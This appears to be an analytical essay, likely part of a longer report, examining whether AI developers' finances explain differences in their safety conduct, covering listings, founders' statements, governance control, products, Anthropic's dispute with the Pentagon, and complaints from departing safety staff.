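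A stock market listing can affect a company before the first day of trading, because people expect it months in advance. Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* that SpaceX was approaching its own listing when it bought xAI. OpenAI was preparing to list as early as autumn 2026 before it began leaning towards 2027, according to Quartz (2026). Constantin reported that OpenAI described July's changes to its safety teams as streamlining before a listing. A company about to sell shares might tidy up its safety policies to avoid bad news, or it might rush out products to show growth. Either way, a comparison that starts on the listing date would miss part of the effect.

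Anthropic's listing may have made OpenAI poorer, which complicates what would otherwise seem a natural comparison, since both companies planned to list and only Anthropic has done so. An investor in both told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from the listing, Landymore reported. If OpenAI now has more lapses than Anthropic, the gap would reflect both Anthropic's new money and OpenAI's lost funding. OpenAI's delay was also partly its own choice, because Altman refused when its advisers offered him a faster listing at a lower valuation.

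## Founders, culture, products and control as rival explanations

Anthropic and xAI both relied on investors' money in 2025, yet Anthropic's safety score that July was more than twice xAI's. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division both had rich parent companies, yet Google DeepMind scored about two-thirds higher. Funding was roughly similar within each pair, so most of these gaps must have other causes. Those causes could also distort any comparison between rich and poor developers.

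The match isn't perfect, since xAI may have been shorter of money than Anthropic that year. But some of the differences in conduct had little to do with cost. The Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic for publishing the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, which costs little. Suppressing dissent also saves little money. The institute found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

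### What the founders have said about risk

Musk warned about AI long before he founded xAI. In 2014 he said at MIT that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", and in 2024 he put the chance that it would end humanity at about 10% to 20%. Altman wrote in February 2015, the year he and Musk helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei said in 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation might be 10% to 25%.

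In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zuckerberg did not sign it. In 2017 he had called people who promoted doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", but in July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it gave away.

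These statements predict conduct badly. Musk's estimate of the danger is close to Amodei's, though they weren't estimating quite the same thing, yet Musk's company has the worst safety score of the five and Amodei's has the best. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months, and he incorporated xAI the same month. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also found that public reassurances from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' behavior.

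More recent calls for restraint involve little commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The institute noted that each call depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that others could verify.

Leaders may also be more worried than they say in public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Legal documents may instead overstate leaders' worry. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential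 risks to humanity". A company that warns investors of a danger is harder to sue over it later, so it would have reason to include such a warning whatever its founders believed.

A founder's real views can still affect both a company's finances and its safety. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI partly over how to handle the risks, so their concern about safety helps explain why Anthropic was an independent company that needed investors. Their concern also raises the independent developers' average safety score, which could hide harm done by tight money. Musk's approach lowers that average and could make tight money look more harmful than it is. The direction of the overall bias depends on whether Anthropic or Musk's company has more influence on the average.

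### Who can overrule the founders

A founder's attitude matters more if nobody can outvote the founder. All five developers have an arrangement that stops ordinary shareholders from taking control.

| Developer | Who has control | Where most people meet its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | Search, consumer chat and business software |
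| Meta's AI division | Mark Zuckerberg | Social networks and messaging |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors | Consumer chat and coding tools |
| Anthropic | Seven founders, with a trust that elects most directors | Business software and coding tools |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | The social network X and consumer chat |

Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before its listing. Anthropic has five classes of ordinary shares and offered the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Its seven founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

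The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of managers and investors, with no shares in the company and no claim on its profits. They are supposed to balance commercial success against the company's public purpose. But Mowshowitz pointed out that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together. He thought it looked like a sound governance body, but not one built for AI safety.

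The Trust's power has also grown with Anthropic's finances. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or as the company reached fundraising targets. Anthropic says that directors chosen by the Trust have since become a majority. If Anthropic became more careful after raising money, the cause might be the new directors rather than the money, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate the two.

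OpenAI's history shows how money can weaken formal control. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the company depended on people who could leave. OpenAI was not short of money at the time, so the episode is evidence about dependence on investors and staff more than about a shortage of cash.

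OpenAI's leaders can override the internal group that advises them on safety, and the Future of Life Institute recommended removing that power. In July 2026, OpenAI placed its safety team inside its research division. The Next Web reported critics' concern that a safety team in that position has less leverage to block a product than one that reports separately.

Founders or special bodies control companies in both groups, so control probably doesn't bias the comparison toward either one. But it makes the companies within each group less alike, which makes any effect of money harder to detect. It also limits Jensen's argument that outside investors discipline a company, because those investors can't replace the people in charge.

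### What the companies sell

Products affect both how a company earns money and what can go wrong. Meta's social networks produce the advertising profits that make it rich, and they also put its chatbots in front of teenagers. X gives Grok a public audience, so an offensive answer can become news within hours, while a mistake in software a bank uses internally may never become public.

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. According to Rijo, in September 2026 it had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 that had brought in more than $10 million. Customers that large can ask for evidence of security before signing a contract. Selling to businesses may also make Anthropic look safer than it is, because failures inside a customer's systems are less visible than failures in a public chatbot. Both effects improve the independent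 group's record and could hide harm from tight money.

Meta and xAI have the lowest safety scores of the five developers. They are also the only two that put chatbots directly into their own social networks, and the only two controlled by one person. Either trait separates the low scorers from the rest better than money does, but both apply to the same two companies, so nobody can tell which matters more. It is also possible that neither matters, since it is easy to find something two companies share after seeing their scores.

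Open weights raise a different problem because anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model and try to strip out its safeguards. The developer can't recall or repair those copies. Several developers have released weights, but Meta went furthest with its Llama models. It could afford to because it earned its money from advertising and didn't need to charge for the models.

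Wealth may therefore be part of the reason a developer releases its weights. Researchers who compare only developers with the same policy on releasing weights would miss this way in which wealth could make a developer less safe, but those who ignore the policy might blame wealth for a decision that came from Zuckerberg's views on open software. With one main example, researchers cannot reliably choose between these approaches.

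### Rivals, lawsuits and the most capable models

Rivalry puts pressure on rich developers as well as poor ones. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as saying that the company expects to lose to its competitors unless it can use AI to speed up its own research, and that it won't slow development alone. Rijo noted that Anthropic said in an amended filing that it might "imminently" reach the level of AI-driven acceleration defined in its own safety policy. Anthropic had plenty of money when it was preparing that filing. If rivalry increases safety lapses at rich and poor developers alike, the gap between the two groups is a poor measure of how dangerous the race is. Rivalry can also hide an effect of money by narrowing that gap.

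The direction of legal exposure's effect is harder to determine. Alphabet and Meta have more assets that a court could take, which should make them more careful, as Shavell's argument predicts. But their large legal departments may also lead them to disclose less. If they do, rich developers would look safer than they are in a count of known lapses, but worse in a score for openness.

Developers with the most capable models attract more money and have more ways to cause harm. According to the Future of Life Institute, by the middle of 2026 Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and could write working attacks without human help, sometimes for less than $50 a run. Anthropic gained both money and dangerous abilities in 2026, so the extra danger could have hidden any improvement that the money paid for. A comparison between the two groups may instead exaggerate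 the benefit of money, because strong models at OpenAI and Anthropic add lapses to the independent group.

### When careful conduct brings in money

Wealth and safety could also be linked because safe developers become rich. This reverse causation would make the hypothesis look better supported than it is. Suppose two developers begin with the same funding and one tests its models more thoroughly. If hospitals and banks prefer that developer, it will have more money and fewer lapses two years later, even though the money didn't make it safer.

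A reputation for safety seems to help with hiring. Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. Coxon also worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

The evidence about investors is mixed. Axios suggested in June 2026 that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its legal duty to balance profit against its public mission. Investors were paying far more than in February, but Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly that its valuation is weak evidence of what they thought of its safety work.

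Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from November's listing and a private share sale held alongside it, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Google put in about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Both had another reason to invest, because they are suppliers that profit when Anthropic spends more on computing.

Anthropic's safety score was already high in mid-2025, and most of its money came in 2026. That timing fits reverse causation, in which safety attracts money, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that programmers liked Claude. Mowshowitz linked Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to customers' dislike of some of its recent models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. Customers who leave over a model's quality probably didn't choose it mainly for its developer's safety policy.

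### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic had always excluded two uses from its contracts: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Officials threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to use emergency powers to force it to remove the exclusions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to remove them.

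Amodei objected to mass surveillance because it was incompatible with democratic values, and to autonomous weapons partly because current AI was too unreliable to control them. Only the objection about reliability is a safety precaution in the ordinary engineering sense. Amodei supported most other military uses and offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable.

The government cancelled a $200 million contract, according to Fortune (2026), and went ahead with the label. The possible losses from the label were much larger, since Anthropic's finance chief estimated that it could reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, S&P Global reported. Domain-b's *Anthropic sues to block Pentagon blacklist, warns of multibillion-dollar revenue collapse* adds that he feared paying more to raise capital and losing between half and all of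 the revenue from defence contractors and other companies that need the department's approval.

Rijo's figures imply that Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $4.7 billion. Even $2 billion in lost sales would have equalled more than 40% of that quarter's revenue. But the high estimates came from court filings in which Anthropic was trying to show that the label would seriously harm it.

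A loss-making company therefore kept an expensive restriction it could have dropped. But Anthropic was securing $30 billion from investors that month, so it wasn't short of cash. The refusal shows that an operating loss doesn't force a developer to drop such a restriction. It doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with six months of cash left, and it is consistent with ample money making principles easier to keep.

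Anthropic's earlier decision to cut off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party is a slightly better test. Anthropic announced the restriction in September 2025, when it still depended on investors and its revenue that quarter was only $1.4 billion. Amodei said the decision had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue. He had a reason to choose a high figure, because he was writing a letter meant to prove Anthropic's loyalty to the United States.

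Critics could read Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon deal as good marketing. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States two days after Amodei's statement, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that more than a million people a day signed up for Claude during the first week of March, and that some ChatGPT users urged one another to cancel after OpenAI signed the deal. The refusal may also have impressed potential recruits, since dozens of researchers and engineers at OpenAI and DeepMind filed a court brief opposing the label.

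The marketing explanation fits what followed better than it fits the decision itself. Amodei might have expected some public sympathy, but he could hardly have counted on a million sign-ups a day. Many of the new users were on the free version, while the threatened revenue came from paying businesses. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the next quarter instead of collapsing as feared, but nobody knows how much more it would have earned without the dispute.

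The legal consequences were still uncertain months later. In August a federal judge ruled that the label was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A second case over a separate label continued, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reported that the Pentagon still treated the company as a risk.

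OpenAI's acceptance of the deal isn't good evidence that tight money weakens restrictions, because OpenAI was raising money easily at the time. AI companies also didn't divide by wealth over military work in general. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned it and had reversed those bans by 2026.

### What people who left have blamed

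Former employees have seen decisions that outsiders can't see, and some have worked at more than one developer. The six below criticised their employer or the industry when they left or soon afterwards.

| Person | Employer and year of leaving | Employer's finances then | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen | Facebook, now Meta, 2021 | Very profitable | Profit put ahead of users' safety |
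| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | Unconstrained | A race set off by Microsoft |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | Dependent on investors | Less freedom to publish research on risks |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Dependent on investors | Products ahead of safety, and too little computing power |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, 2026 | Unconstrained | Rivalry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | Probably constrained | Speed and careless working habits |

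Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including four months at Anthropic, and said the two companies were focused on beating each other, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that pressure to race forces developers to cut corners, and that what seemed like excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. But he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his account is mostly a forecast about Anthropic.

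Robinson observed OpenAI for much longer. In his three and a half years there, he oversaw the writing of safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's safety framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. He argued that OpenAI relied on trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI developers to plan slowly and build in several layers of protection, as nuclear plants do.

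Robinson resigned about a month after OpenAI began struggling to raise money, but the habits he described had developed while it was raising money easily, so culture explains them better than a recent shortage does. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed its safety tests. Delaying a flagship model is expensive for a company that needs to impress investors, so a shortage of money had not made OpenAI release everything it could.

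Leike came closest to describing a shortage when he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. A richer OpenAI might have had enough for both safety research and new products. But Leike also said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and a company with those priorities could use up any amount of computing power on products.

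Kokotajlo complained to Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in which research on risks was appropriate to publish. Letting researchers publish costs almost nothing, so this looks more like protecting the company's image than saving money.

Haugen and Hinton both worked for rich companies. Haugen told the US Senate that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its networks safer but had put "astronomical profits" first. She was talking about social media, not advanced AI, but the same executives later ran Meta's AI work. Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said Google had been a careful steward until Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and threatened Google's main business. He later added that Google had acted very responsibly. Neither complaint depends on a shortage of money, and Hinton was describing a rich company that sped up because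 a competitor did.

Current employees have voiced similar concerns about rivalry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at several leading developers asked the US government to support ways of slowing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but said the company was "trying its best", quoted in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

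The number of public critics at each company is a poor measure of its safety, because personal finances affect who speaks and what they say. Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which makes his criticism more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Meta's enforcement of such an agreement could also deter criticism.

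These accounts are good evidence that people inside both rich and poor companies felt pressure to move quickly. They are much weaker evidence about the role of money, because none of the six people was in charge of a company's budget. A researcher may know that a request for more computing power failed but not why, and a manager who says there isn't enough money may only mean that the company had other priorities.
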